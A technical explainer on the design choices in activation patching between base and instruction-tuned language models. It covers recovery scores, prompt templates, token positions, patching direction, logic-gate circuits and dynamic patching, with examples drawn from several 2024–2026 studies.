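# Design choices in activation patching between base and instruction-tuned language models

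## What it means to patch activations between a base model and its tuned version

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network once and saves some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output. During a second run, the researcher overwrites the corresponding activations with the saved ones and looks at how the output changes. Most work on language models has used one model and two prompts. The cross-model form uses one prompt and two models. The base model is normally the checkpoint from pretraining on a large body of text, and the tuned model is the same network after instruction tuning or other further training. Researchers hope to find where in the network the further training changed the computation.

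### From tokens to next-token scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of a few thousand numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer takes the current vectors as input and adds its output to them. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream.

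A layer has two parts. Attention comes first, and moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current position and the earlier ones, and brings back a weighted mix of what it finds there. It cannot look ahead. Then comes a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each position separately and whose hidden units go by the name of neurons. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the two steps as follows, with z_l for the residual stream after layer l and Norm for a rescaling of the vector:

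z′_l = z_(l−1) + Attn_l(Norm(z_(l−1)))

z_l = z′_l + MLP_l(Norm(z′_l))

Each head or neuron adds its own term to the sum, so an experimenter can patch it by swapping that term and leaving the others as they were. "Component" means anything that adds such a term, whether an attention head, a whole attention layer, an MLP layer or a neuron.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits s into probabilities:

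p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If "Rome" has a logit of 5 and "Paris" a logit of 3, then "Rome" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "Paris", regardless of the other tokens' logits.

The model produces its answer from the final position, so attention must carry any information from earlier in the prompt to that position. The prompts in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) contain a text followed by a question about it. Some information about the text reaches the final position through the question's tokens, and the final position also attends to the text directly at every layer. A patch is therefore defined by both a layer and a set of token positions, and changing either can change the result.

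### What post-training does to a base model

A base model continues text. If asked how to boil an egg, it may well add more cooking questions, because web pages often look like that. Developers turn it into an assistant in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the usual form of instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In preference training, it learns to favour answers that people or other AI systems rate more highly. One common method, direct preference optimization, trains it on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. All of these stages change the model's existing weights but not its architecture.

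Researchers disagree about how deep the adjustment goes. One influential view, which Laubrock discusses as the "superficial alignment hypothesis", is that a model gets its knowledge in pretraining, while post-training mostly teaches it format and style. If so, we might expect the tuned model's internal states to closely resemble the base model's until near the end of the computation. Patching activations between the two models is one way to test this.

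### One model, two prompts

Ordinary activation patching takes place within one model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves an activation, such as the output of one MLP layer. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing that layer's output with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the layer's output carries some information about which landmark the prompt names. The experimenter repeats this for every MLP layer.

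The two prompts share their language, their grammar and the fact that a place name comes next. Patching can only reveal components that handle what differs between the runs, which here is the landmark. If the source were instead an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same procedure would show where the model represents the language.

### Two models, one prompt

In the cross-model form the prompt stays fixed and the weights differ. The model whose activations the experimenter copies is the donor, and the model whose run receives them is the recipient. The steps are these:

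1. Choose a prompt x and give both models exactly the same tokens, so that the seventh position in one run corresponds to the seventh in the other.
2. Run the donor on x and record the activation a at the chosen component and positions.
3. Run the recipient on x, and overwrite its own a with the donor's.
4. Let the recipient compute everything later from the altered state.
5. Score the output with some metric m, and score the unpatched donor and recipient in the same way.
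6. Repeat over many prompts, and over the layers or components of interest.

Step 4 can go wrong because language models normally save time by storing the intermediate results (keys and values) that attention looks up at earlier positions. Results stored before the patch would carry the old state into the new run. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, therefore discards them and recomputes the whole sequence for every patch. To check the code, Zhou also patches each model's own state back into itself, which reproduces the original logits exactly.

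Sun and colleagues set the two forms side by side in the notation of causal inference, where "do" means that the experimenter forces a variable to a value. Slightly adapted, with a(x; M) for the activation that model M computes on x:

One model, two prompts: M(x_destination | do(a ← a(x_source; M)))

Two models, one prompt: M_recipient(x | do(a ← a(x; M_donor)))

The second line describes a hybrid run, a forward pass in which each model does part of the computation. In the extreme case, the experimenter replaces the full residual stream at the output of one layer, at every token position. The hybrid then consists of the donor's lower layers followed by the recipient's upper layers, which researchers call model stitching.

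A donor activation from layer 16 reflects every weight that tuning changed in layers 1 to 16. If patching it makes the recipient behave like the donor, the tuned signal is present at that location and later layers can use it, but tuning may not have changed any weights there. Sun and colleagues tested this distinction on base and instruction-tuned Llama models by transplanting weights as well as activations. On a task that requires answers in capital letters, activation patching in the 3-billion-parameter pair identified heads in the middle layers and neurons near them. Weight transplants identified mostly neurons in the early layers, with little overlap between the two sets.

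### The recovery score

Raw changes in a metric are hard to compare across prompts and models, so experimenters often express a patch's effect as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

R = (m_patched − m_recipient) / (m_donor − m_recipient)

*Test, then Route* (2026), a single-model study, defines its score this way, using the difference between two logits. R = 0 means the patch had no effect, and R = 1 means it moved the recipient all the way to the donor. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same ratio as a percentage but computes it from the probability of the correct answer.

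In an invented example, the tuned model refuses a request, and the metric is the logit of "I" (as in "I can't help with that") minus the logit of "Sure". The base model scores −1 and the tuned model 3. Patching one layer tuned-into-base (the donor is named first) gives 2, so R = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75. If the opposite patch, base-into-tuned, also gives 2, the recipient is now the tuned model and R = (2 − 3) / (−1 − 3) = 0.25. The same metric value gives a different R because R measures how far the patch moves the metric from the recipient's unpatched score.

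Nothing in the formula keeps R between 0 and 1, and real hybrids do leave that range. Laubrock asked models whether texts came from a human or an AI, and scored how well their answers separated the two kinds. On this scale 0 is chance, and a negative value means that the model ranked the texts the wrong way round. For summaries of textbook chapters, the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B scored 0.43 and the version after supervised fine-tuning −0.04. Laubrock then patched the fine-tuned model's residual stream into the base model, after layer 12, at the positions following the text. The hybrid scored −0.48, worse than either parent:

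R = (−0.48 − 0.43) / (−0.04 − 0.43) ≈ 1.94

Patching can also move the base model's score away from the fine-tuned model's. With the question placed before the text, the base model scored 0.36 and the fine-tuned model scored −0.19. Patching the fine-tuned model's states into the base model at the question, after layer 16, raised the base model's score to 0.55, giving an R of about −0.35.

The recipient's upper layers received a combination of states that neither model produces by itself, and they responded in a way that neither model does, so the first figure does not mean that those positions account for 194% of the effect. Laubrock adds that these judgments were close to chance, where a small disturbance can change which texts get which judgment. The study's control task could not rule out this explanation, because the models did much better than chance on it.

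A second weakness of R is that its denominator is close to zero when the two models barely differ on the metric. In Laubrock's control task, judging whether statements about assorted facts were true, OLMo 2 7B scored 1.78 before supervised fine-tuning and 1.74 after it. Stitched hybrids differed from their parents by at most 0.08, which is tiny on that scale but twice the gap between the parents. R would make this small variation look like a large effect. Laubrock tried to locate a change only in models whose answers had changed substantially, which seems the right policy.

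Averaging can bring the problem back even when the average gap is large. Sun and colleagues divide by the gap separately for each prompt and then take the mean. Suppose a patch moves one prompt by 1.0 out of a gap of 2.0, and another by −0.2 out of a gap of 0.05. The scores are 0.5 and −4, with a mean of −1.75. Dividing the total movement by the total gap instead gives 0.39. Both procedures are legitimate, but averaging the per-prompt scores lets prompts on which the models nearly agree dominate the result. Publishing the three raw scores next to R is easy and lets readers see when this has happened.

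### Why the exchange can work at all

Patching activations between a base model and its tuned version can work because tuning starts from the base model's weights. If tuning changes those weights only modestly, a direction in the residual stream means roughly the same thing in both models. The residual stream's directions have no labels, so two networks that started from different random weights could store the same information along quite different directions, and a vector from one would be meaningless in the other.

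Patching activations between a base model and its tuned version assumes that the two represent information in compatible ways. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found that activations from fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B worked in the original model, even though, as they noted, the versions could have been using different subspaces or scales. Later studies have also tested this assumption, but their tests vary in strength.

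Laubrock compared activations using centered kernel alignment, a similarity index that equals 1 when two models arrange the same inputs identically. At the text positions, the index was between 0.97 and 0.999 in three model families. At the position that produces the answer, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, and in the Gemma 3 models the median there was only 0.20 to 0.31. Laubrock warns that the index runs high with so few texts. A bigger problem for patching is that the index ignores rotations, so two models could score 1 while storing everything along different axes, and a patch between them would still fail. Laubrock also tested compatibility more directly by stitching models together. All of the stitched models for OLMo 2 and Apertus still produced fluent text, which would be unlikely if the upper layers couldn't use the lower layers' output.

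Zhou tested whether rotation distorts patching results in five released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Zhou used half the prompts to fit the rotation that best aligns one model's states with the other's, then repeated the patching experiment on the remaining prompts with and without that rotation. The effect under study was 1.609 logits without the correction and 1.615 with it, so a single global rotation is not distorting those results. The test could still miss a mismatch confined to a few directions, and a heavily retrained model might fail it. The Gemma 3 figures justify running such checks on each new pair.

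### Where the method came from

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) borrows an example from Judea Pearl. A drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Separating the drug's direct effect from its effect through aspirin requires varying the two independently. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables, like the aspirin. Their treatment was a change of wording, from "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", and their outcome was the relative probability of "he" and "she". Researchers can run the same sentence through a network with and without the treatment, which they can't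 do with a single patient.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a variant called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on a factual prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, and then restored single internal states from the clean run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points, or about 47%.

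All of that work was within a single model. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues introduced a two-model version, which they called cross-model activation patching, in a study of how models track which object is in which box. In this version, post-training itself is the treatment, in Pearl's terms.

Researchers who patch activations between a base model and its tuned version have to make several choices before they see a result. They choose which tokens to patch and whether to keep patching while the model generates its answer. They also choose which model supplies the activations, which is related to the choice between denoising and noising in single-model work. They then decide how to score the output, whether to replace a whole layer, one component or a single path between components, and whether to let the change affect later layers.

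## Which tokens are replaced, and whether the patch lasts through the answer

Both models must receive the same token ids, the integers a tokenizer produces from the text. A base model and its tuned version nearly always share a tokenizer, but their prompts can still differ. If the tuned model's prompt has five extra tokens at the front, its seventh position holds the second token of the text, while the base model's holds the seventh. An experimenter can realign the positions, but the tuned model's activations still reflect the five extra tokens. The patch then includes the effects of different prompts as well as different weights.

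Researchers who patch between two prompts in one model can tolerate a difference between the prompts because they are studying that difference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) pairs positions in prompts of different lengths by locating section markers that both prompts contain and interpolating between them. For example, a token halfway between two markers is paired with the token halfway between the same markers in the other prompt. Using this method to patch between two models would leave the unwanted difference between the prompts in place.

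### Finding a prompt that suits both models

Developers train tuned models on conversations wrapped in a chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A base model has seen little or nothing of that layout, so plain text suits it. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) treats plain text as unfamiliar input for a tuned model, which is normally used with the template. Experimenters can give both models plain text, give both the template, or give each model its usual format, but each option distorts something.

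Laubrock gave both models the same plain text to isolate the effect of post-training, and also queried the tuned models in their templates. The unit of Laubrock's separation scores is d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that the model leans further towards "AI" for a randomly chosen AI text than for a randomly chosen human one, and z converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and an AUC of 0.76 gives about 1. On textbook summaries, the base version of OLMo 2 7B had a d′ of −0.12. The final tuned version scored −0.44 with the same plain prompt and −0.16 in its chat template. Comparing the base model on plain text with the tuned model in its template would therefore suggest that post-training changed almost nothing. The same mixed comparison exaggerates the change for Gemma 3 12B, whose base model scored 1.64 and whose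 tuned model scored 0.68 on plain text and 0.27 in its template.

Zhou tested how much of the difference between a tuned model run with a template and a base model run without one can come from the template. Each tuned model wrote one continuation per prompt, and Zhou fed those exact tokens to the base model without a template and to the tuned model both with and without it. In each case, Zhou measured how far the prediction readable at a late layer was from the model's own final prediction, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, in nats. The tuned model's figure exceeded the base model's by 1.181 nats with the template and by 0.549 without it, so the template accounts for more than half of the larger gap. This experiment involved no patching, but a patch between a templated tuned run and a plain base run would mix the effects of template and tuning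 in the same way.

When both prompts include the chat template, their token ids match and the tuned model behaves as it does for users, but the base model has to process tokens it has had little training on. Inserting the tuned model's activations at those tokens may help only because the base model's own activations there were not useful. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, found that system-prompt and template tokens carried much of the change made by several narrow fine-tunes, but their unmodified models were already instruction-tuned and had been trained on the template.

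Plain shared text looks like the best default, provided the tuned model still shows the behaviour being studied. If a tuned model refuses dangerous requests inside its template but answers them in plain text, the plain-text run contains no refusal to transfer. Reporting the tuned model's score in both formats, as Laubrock did, lets readers check whether the behaviour persists without the template. No single wording is neutral either. When Laubrock put the question before the text instead of after it, the measured effect of post-training on a given model and set of texts shifted by 0.30 on average, compared with a mean absolute effect of 0.43.

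### All positions, the last one, or a chosen span

Within one model, replacing the residual stream at every position turns the rest of the run into an exact copy of the source run, whichever layer is patched, because the later layers depend only on the inserted states. *Temporal Preference Concepts* therefore patches the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice. Between two models, replacing every position stitches the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other. The result can vary with the layer patched, but it doesn't show where in the prompt the models differ.

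Patching only the last position takes little compute, and near the top of the network it is bound to work. At lower layers it can miss a lot, because attention in the remaining layers still draws on earlier positions, which hold the recipient's own states.

The alternative is to choose spans by their role in the prompt. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) patches between two prompts in one model, and its spans include the key words of the instruction and the last token before the answer. It also patches a span as a negative control, to detect answers that flip only because of token position or the size of the activations.

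Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, patched the final token of an instruction, usually its full stop, into a prompt that contained the question but no instruction. They did this separately within the base, supervised fine-tuned and preference-trained checkpoints of OLMo 2, then compared the results, rather than patching activations from one checkpoint into another. Patching that one token was enough to move the right answer up the model's ranking. In every checkpoint, patching it at two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of the two single-layer effects. A weak effect at one layer is therefore poor evidence that a position doesn't matter.

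### Laubrock's authorship experiments

Laubrock patched between released checkpoints and compared positions directly. The main prompt, in German, stated that a text came from either a human or an AI, presented the text, asked which it was, and ended with the answer cue "Antwort:". The score for each text was the log probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the two options. Across six model families and three sets of texts, post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. The models' activations did contain information that distinguished the two kinds of text, since linear probes (simple classifiers trained on those activations) separated the textbook summaries with a median d′ of 3.70.

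OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 come with a checkpoint for every stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, nearly all of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, which took OLMo 2 from −0.12 to −0.50 and caused the fall in Apertus described earlier. Laubrock therefore exchanged activations between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, called "the tuned model" from here on.

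The first experiments stitched together layers from the two models, and the results suggested that the deficit comes from the early layers. Apertus scored 0.59, at least as good as the base model, when its first 8 of 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the tuned one. It scored −0.50 when the first 8 came from the tuned model and the rest from the base model. In OLMo 2, taking the first 16 layers from the base model restored base-level performance, and taking just the first 6 from the tuned model was enough to produce the full deficit.

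To find where in the prompt the difference is, Laubrock replaced the residual stream after a given layer, either across the whole prompt or in just one part of it. The parts were the opening instruction, the judged text, everything that follows the text (the question and the cue "Antwort:"), and the last token by itself. The table gives d′ on the textbook summaries after replacement at layer 16. The OLMo 2 ranges for the judged text cover all 12 layers Laubrock tested, from layer 2 to layer 32.

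| Recipient | Unpatched | Donor's states at the judged text | Donor's states after the text | Donor, unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2 tuned | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Apertus base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 | −0.04 |
| Apertus tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

In OLMo 2, patching the states at the judged text did not transfer the difference between the models at any layer, in either direction. Patching the states after the text transferred it from layer 12 onward. Below layer 12, the difference was spread across token positions. At layers 6 to 10, patching in the tuned model's states at the instruction before the text moved the base model 34–48% of the way to the tuned model, about as far as patching the states after the text.

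Apertus behaved differently in its lower half. At layers 2 to 12, the tuned model's text states lowered the base model's value from 0.43 to between 0.21 and 0.33, closing 22–46% of the gap. In the other direction, the base model's text states closed 30–64% of the gap at layers 4 to 12. From layer 14, the text states had no effect in Apertus either, so patching only at layer 16 would have missed the difference between the two models.

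Like the layer-12 hybrid described earlier, several of these overshot the whole gap. At layer 16, the tuned states after the text gave a recovery score of about 181% in Apertus base and 129% in OLMo 2 base. Among the stitched models, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids lay reliably outside the range of their parents. The contrast between positions is easier to trust than the exact shares, partly because it recurred on a set of short chat messages, where no stitched hybrid fell outside its parents' range. On those messages, replacing the text states at layer 16 moved d′ by at most 0.04. Replacing the states after the text moved d′ from −0.23 to −0.75 in Apertus base (the tuned model scored −0.73) and from −0.07 to 0.34 in OLMo 2 base (tuned, 0.38). The final position alone accounted for between a third and two thirds of the difference, so patching only that position would have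 understated it.

### Judging negated statements

Laubrock's other main judgment was whether a statement such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true. Here fine-tuning improved the answers, raising d′ on 748 pairs of true and false statements from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest measurable value, in Apertus. Probes on both base models distinguished true from false statements perfectly, so again the base models represented information that they did not use in their answers.

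In OLMo 2, the information behind the repair seems to form at the statement and then move towards the answer. In a test with 100 pairs and patching at 12 layers, the tuned model's states at the statement closed 22% of the gap at layer 10, 82% at layer 12, 67% at layer 14, 33% at layer 16 and none from layer 20 onwards. The share closed by the states after the statement rose from 37% at layer 12 to 97% at layer 16. Patching the final position alone produced the repair only from layer 20 onwards. An earlier round of patching had suggested that the repair sits mostly after the statement, but it covered only layers 8 and 16.

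In this prompt the question came before the statement, so it might have influenced the model's states at the statement tokens. Laubrock reran the test with the statement first, and patching the statement's states still closed 75% of the gap at layer 12. Fine-tuning had evidently changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, regardless of the question.

Apertus again differed from the other models. Patching the states at its statement tokens never closed more than 23% of the gap, while patching the states after the statement closed 96% by layer 10. In Gemma 3 12B, whose base model seldom answered with "True" or "False", the positions before the statement accounted for 90% of the repair at layer 16 of 48, while those after it accounted for 9%.

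A patch at the later positions also transfers the information they took from the text in lower layers, so it does not show at which positions the model computed the difference. Patching the text itself at layer 16 may be too late to have an effect, because the question's tokens already contain information from the recipient's own version of the text. Laubrock notes that replacing the text's states at all layers up to a given depth at once would distinguish these possibilities, but did not run that test.

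### Keeping the patch in place while the model writes

A single patched forward pass yields one next-token distribution, which is enough for a one-word answer. But a refusal or an explanation is dozens or hundreds of tokens long, and the donor's run on the prompt has no activations for the positions of these new tokens.

An experimenter can patch only the prompt. The patched states still influence the answer, because new tokens attend to keys and values that higher layers computed from them. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), which patches between a clean and a corrupted run, applies the patch while the model reads the prompt and turns it off during token-by-token generation. Otherwise, the patch would write the saved prompt activations into every new token. An experimenter can also patch a single step of the answer. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses two runs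 of one model on the same prompt to test whether one step can redirect an answer. It replaces the state at one layer and one generation step, then lets the model generate the rest of the answer without patching.

To keep the donor involved throughout, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, developed dynamic activation patching:

1. Run the donor on the prompt and save the activations of the chosen neurons.
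2. Run the recipient on the same tokens, with those neurons overwritten by the saved values and everything else left free.
3. Take the recipient's next token and append it to the text.
4. Run both models on the longer text, and repeat until the answer ends.

The donor always receives the text the hybrid has generated so far, so their token ids match at every step. The drawback is that both models have to run for every token.

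Chen and colleagues trained the pretrained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B models on dialogues, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO) using human judgments about harmful answers. The resulting safety-trained model was the donor, and the recipient was either the dialogue-trained model or the original pretrained one. To choose neurons, they gave the dialogue-trained and safety-trained models the same answers as input and ranked each neuron by the root mean square difference between its activations in the two. They kept the top 20,000, or 3–6% of each model's neurons.

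A separate model scored the safety of the answers, with lower values for safer text. The hybrids wrote up to 128 tokens per answer, always taking the most probable token. These are the scores on a set of harmful questions called BeaverTails, with the recovery score worked out from them:

| Recipient | Unpatched | Patched | Donor | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, dialogue-trained | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
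| Mistral, dialogue-trained | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma, dialogue-trained | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| Llama 2, pretrained | 2.2 | −7.2 | −11.8 | 67% |
| Mistral, pretrained | −1.6 | −9.4 | −13.5 | 66% |
| Gemma, pretrained | 1.1 | −8.1 | −13.6 | 63% |

Chen and colleagues report that patching about 20,000 neurons recovers over 90% of the donor's safety performance in the dialogue-trained models. The 2025 published version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, repeats the figure. It holds for Llama 2 and Mistral when measured as a share of the gap between recipient and donor. Gemma reaches 93% only if one divides the patched score by the donor's, which counts safety the recipient already had as an effect of the patch. For the pretrained recipients, the closest case to a comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, about two thirds is the fairer figure.

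Replacing 20,000 random neurons, spread evenly across layers, had no effect on safety. This rules out the idea that any large patch would affect safety. The control is weak, though, because most neurons barely changed in training, and overwriting a value with nearly the same value should have no effect. The patches did little damage to general ability. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts text better, stayed at 5.4 for the dialogue-trained Llama 2 and rose from 5.1 to 5.6 for the pretrained one.

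The training method made transfer unusually easy. Chen and colleagues trained with (IA)³, which freezes the original weights and learns only a scaling factor for each activation, and they applied it only to the MLP layers. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons, Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is the fixed vector it scales. (IA)³ changes aᵢ to sᵢaᵢ but not vᵢ, so a copied activation adds the same vector to the residual stream in the recipient as in the donor. Because the models differ only in these scaling factors, patching every neuron would reproduce the donor exactly.

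Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the vectors, from vᵢ to vᵢ′. The donor's neuron then writes aᵢ′vᵢ′, while the same activation patched into the recipient writes aᵢ′vᵢ. Fine-tuning changes the attention weights too, and patching MLP neurons doesn't replace those. Chen and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how full fine-tuning would affect their result. Their experiment shows that dynamic patching can sustain a behaviour throughout a long answer, but its recovery figures may not hold for released instruction-tuned models.

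### Fixed answers and free answers

Experimenters can score a long answer without letting the hybrid write one. In teacher forcing, they feed the model a fixed answer and add up the log probability it gives each token in turn:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) compares a base model with a preference-tuned one. Both models process the same prompt with an answer that people preferred and with one they rejected. The patch swaps one layer's activations between the models, and the outcome is the change in log p(preferred) − log p(rejected). Every token is known in advance, so the positions match and neither model has to generate text. This shows whether the patch shifts the model's preference between two existing answers, but the patched model might still be very unlikely to write either of them.

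Free generation tests whether the behaviour appears, but it can hide large effects and magnify small ones. Suppose a model always outputs the most probable token and has two possible openings, one that refuses and one that complies. A patch that raises the refusal's probability from 0.05 to 0.45 leaves the output unchanged, while one that raises it from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the whole answer, because each later token depends on the opening.

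Zhou replaced the late MLP layers of the tuned Gemma 3 4B with those of the base model, then tested the hybrid both on fixed tokens and on answers it wrote itself. On fixed tokens, the replacement reduced the distance between the late layers' predictions and the final prediction by 0.822 nats. When the hybrid wrote answers of up to 512 tokens, blind comparisons favoured the unmodified model on 94.7% of assistant-style prompts. Zhou picked Gemma because it had shown the largest effects on fixed tokens, so the effects may well be smaller in other models.

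Teacher forcing also requires choosing which model's answer to use as the fixed continuation. In the template experiment, Zhou found a weaker separation between the two formats when the base model had written the continuation. One compromise is to keep the opening that the two models' answers share and score only the first token where they differ.

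## Patching the tuned model into the base model, or the reverse

Patching between two prompts can go in two directions. Denoising copies activations from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it, to find patches that restore the behaviour. Noising copies activations the other way, to find patches that break the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that each method can find components that the other misses. The same is true of patching between two models, where the experimenter has to choose which model supplies the activations.

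### Which direction counts as denoising

If tuning added the behaviour, as it usually does with refusal, then patching the tuned model's states into the base model is denoising and the reverse is noising. If tuning removed the behaviour, the labels swap. Both cases can occur in a single pair of checkpoints. Supervised fine-tuning made OLMo 2 better at judging negated statements but worse at telling AI texts from human ones. When Laubrock patched the tuned model's states into the base model, this was therefore denoising for negation and noising for authorship.

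Whether a patch counts as denoising or noising can depend on how one describes the behaviour. A model tuned to answer every question in German has also stopped answering in English. Patching its states into the base model is therefore denoising if the behaviour is described as answering in German, and noising if it is described as answering in English. Naming the behaviour and the donor model is clearer than writing only that a patch "denoised" the model.

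### AND circuits and OR circuits

The two directions give different results when components depend on each other. Suppose tuning changed components A and B, and a later component, C, triggers a refusal. In an AND circuit, C triggers the refusal only if both A and B have their tuned values. In an OR circuit, one tuned value is enough.

| A | B | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | base | complies | complies |
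| tuned | base | complies | refuses |
| base | tuned | complies | refuses |
| tuned | tuned | refuses | refuses |

Denoising starts in the top row because the recipient is the base model. Replacing one component leads to one of the two middle rows. In the AND circuit, the hybrid still complies, so denoising single components misses both A and B. In the OR circuit, the hybrid refuses after either replacement, so denoising finds both.

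Noising starts in the bottom row and leads to the same two middle rows. In the AND circuit, replacing either component stops the refusal, so noising finds both. In the OR circuit, the model still refuses after either replacement, so noising misses both. Heimersheim and Nanda correctly conclude that noising suits AND circuits and denoising suits OR circuits, but they write that denoising finds only one component of the OR circuit, where the logic requires "noising".

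If the contributions of A and B add, patching in either direction gives the same effect for A. Any difference between the two effects equals the interaction between A and B.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove these results for simple gates and point out that testing order can matter in searches that leave each patch in place before testing the next component. If such a search denoises an AND circuit and tests A first, patching A does nothing, but patching B then restores the behaviour because A is already patched. The search therefore returns only B, but it would have returned only A if it had tested B first.

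They also looked for gates within GPT-2 small alone, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They classed a connection between components as AND if they found it only by noising, as OR if they found it only by denoising, and as additive if they found it by both. Removing one AND connection changed the output about as much as removing two. Removing one OR connection changed little, but this was almost guaranteed, since noising had already failed to find those connections. A more informative result is that connections in an OR group came almost exclusively from components with the same function, while those in an AND group typically came from components with different functions. Both searches must keep about the same number of connections, because an additive connection that one search happens to drop will look like part of a gate.

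Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the problem with OR circuits using two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would make it seem that neither mattered. Mueller argues that redundancy is common in neural networks and recommends intervening in both directions, but concedes that nobody had yet shown two components of a large language model acting as fully redundant causes at the same time, and that contributions more often add up. Backup components, which take over when an experimenter disables another component, are better documented, and they behave like an OR circuit.

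The choice of metric can also make two components with additive effects look like a logic gate. In a hypothetical example, the base model's logit difference between a refusing and a complying opening is −3, and the tuned versions of components A and B each add 4, so patching in one gives 1 and patching in both gives 5. Measured in logits, each component has an effect of 4 in either patching direction. If the experimenter records only whether the model refuses, the pair looks like an OR gate, because either tuned component is enough to produce a refusal. If the base model's logit difference is −5 instead, the totals are −1 and 3, and the pair looks like an AND gate because refusal requires both.

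### What sufficiency and necessity mean for a hybrid

Heimersheim and Nanda treat successful denoising as evidence that the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and successful noising as evidence that they are necessary to maintain it. Both conclusions depend on the recipient's remaining layers. If the tuned state at layer 16 makes the base model refuse, that state is sufficient given the base model's layers from 17 upwards. Those layers may still perform much of the computation that produces the refusal, and the result shows only that tuning did not have to change them.

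The same restriction applies to necessity. If patching the base model's layer 16 state into the tuned model stops it from refusing, the tuned model's later layers cannot produce the refusal without the tuned state. If they can rebuild that state from other token positions, the model will still refuse, even though the tuned state contributes to the refusal in an unpatched run.

A successful patch also carries the results of the donor's computation in earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds both words' embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron. Its saved activation already reflects the head's output, so the head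 doesn't need to be restored separately.

When the patch covers the whole residual stream at every position, the same experiment tests whether the tuned model's lower layers are sufficient and whether its upper layers are necessary. Patching the tuned model's activations into the base model at layer 16 produces a stitched model, with tuned layers up to 16 and base layers above. Replacing the tuned model's layers above 16 with the base model's produces the same model. If it refuses, the tuned lower layers are sufficient for refusal and the tuned upper layers are unnecessary. Reporting these as two findings would count the same evidence twice.

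*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows, in an experiment on factual knowledge, that patching results can depend heavily on which model receives the activations. It compares pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their instruction-tuned versions and with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning. The experiment used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and measured the log odds of "TRUE" against "FALSE". Patching from the true statement to the false one within each Llama model gave almost the same map of important layers and tokens before and after instruction tuning, with correlations between 0.98 and 1.00 across seven datasets.

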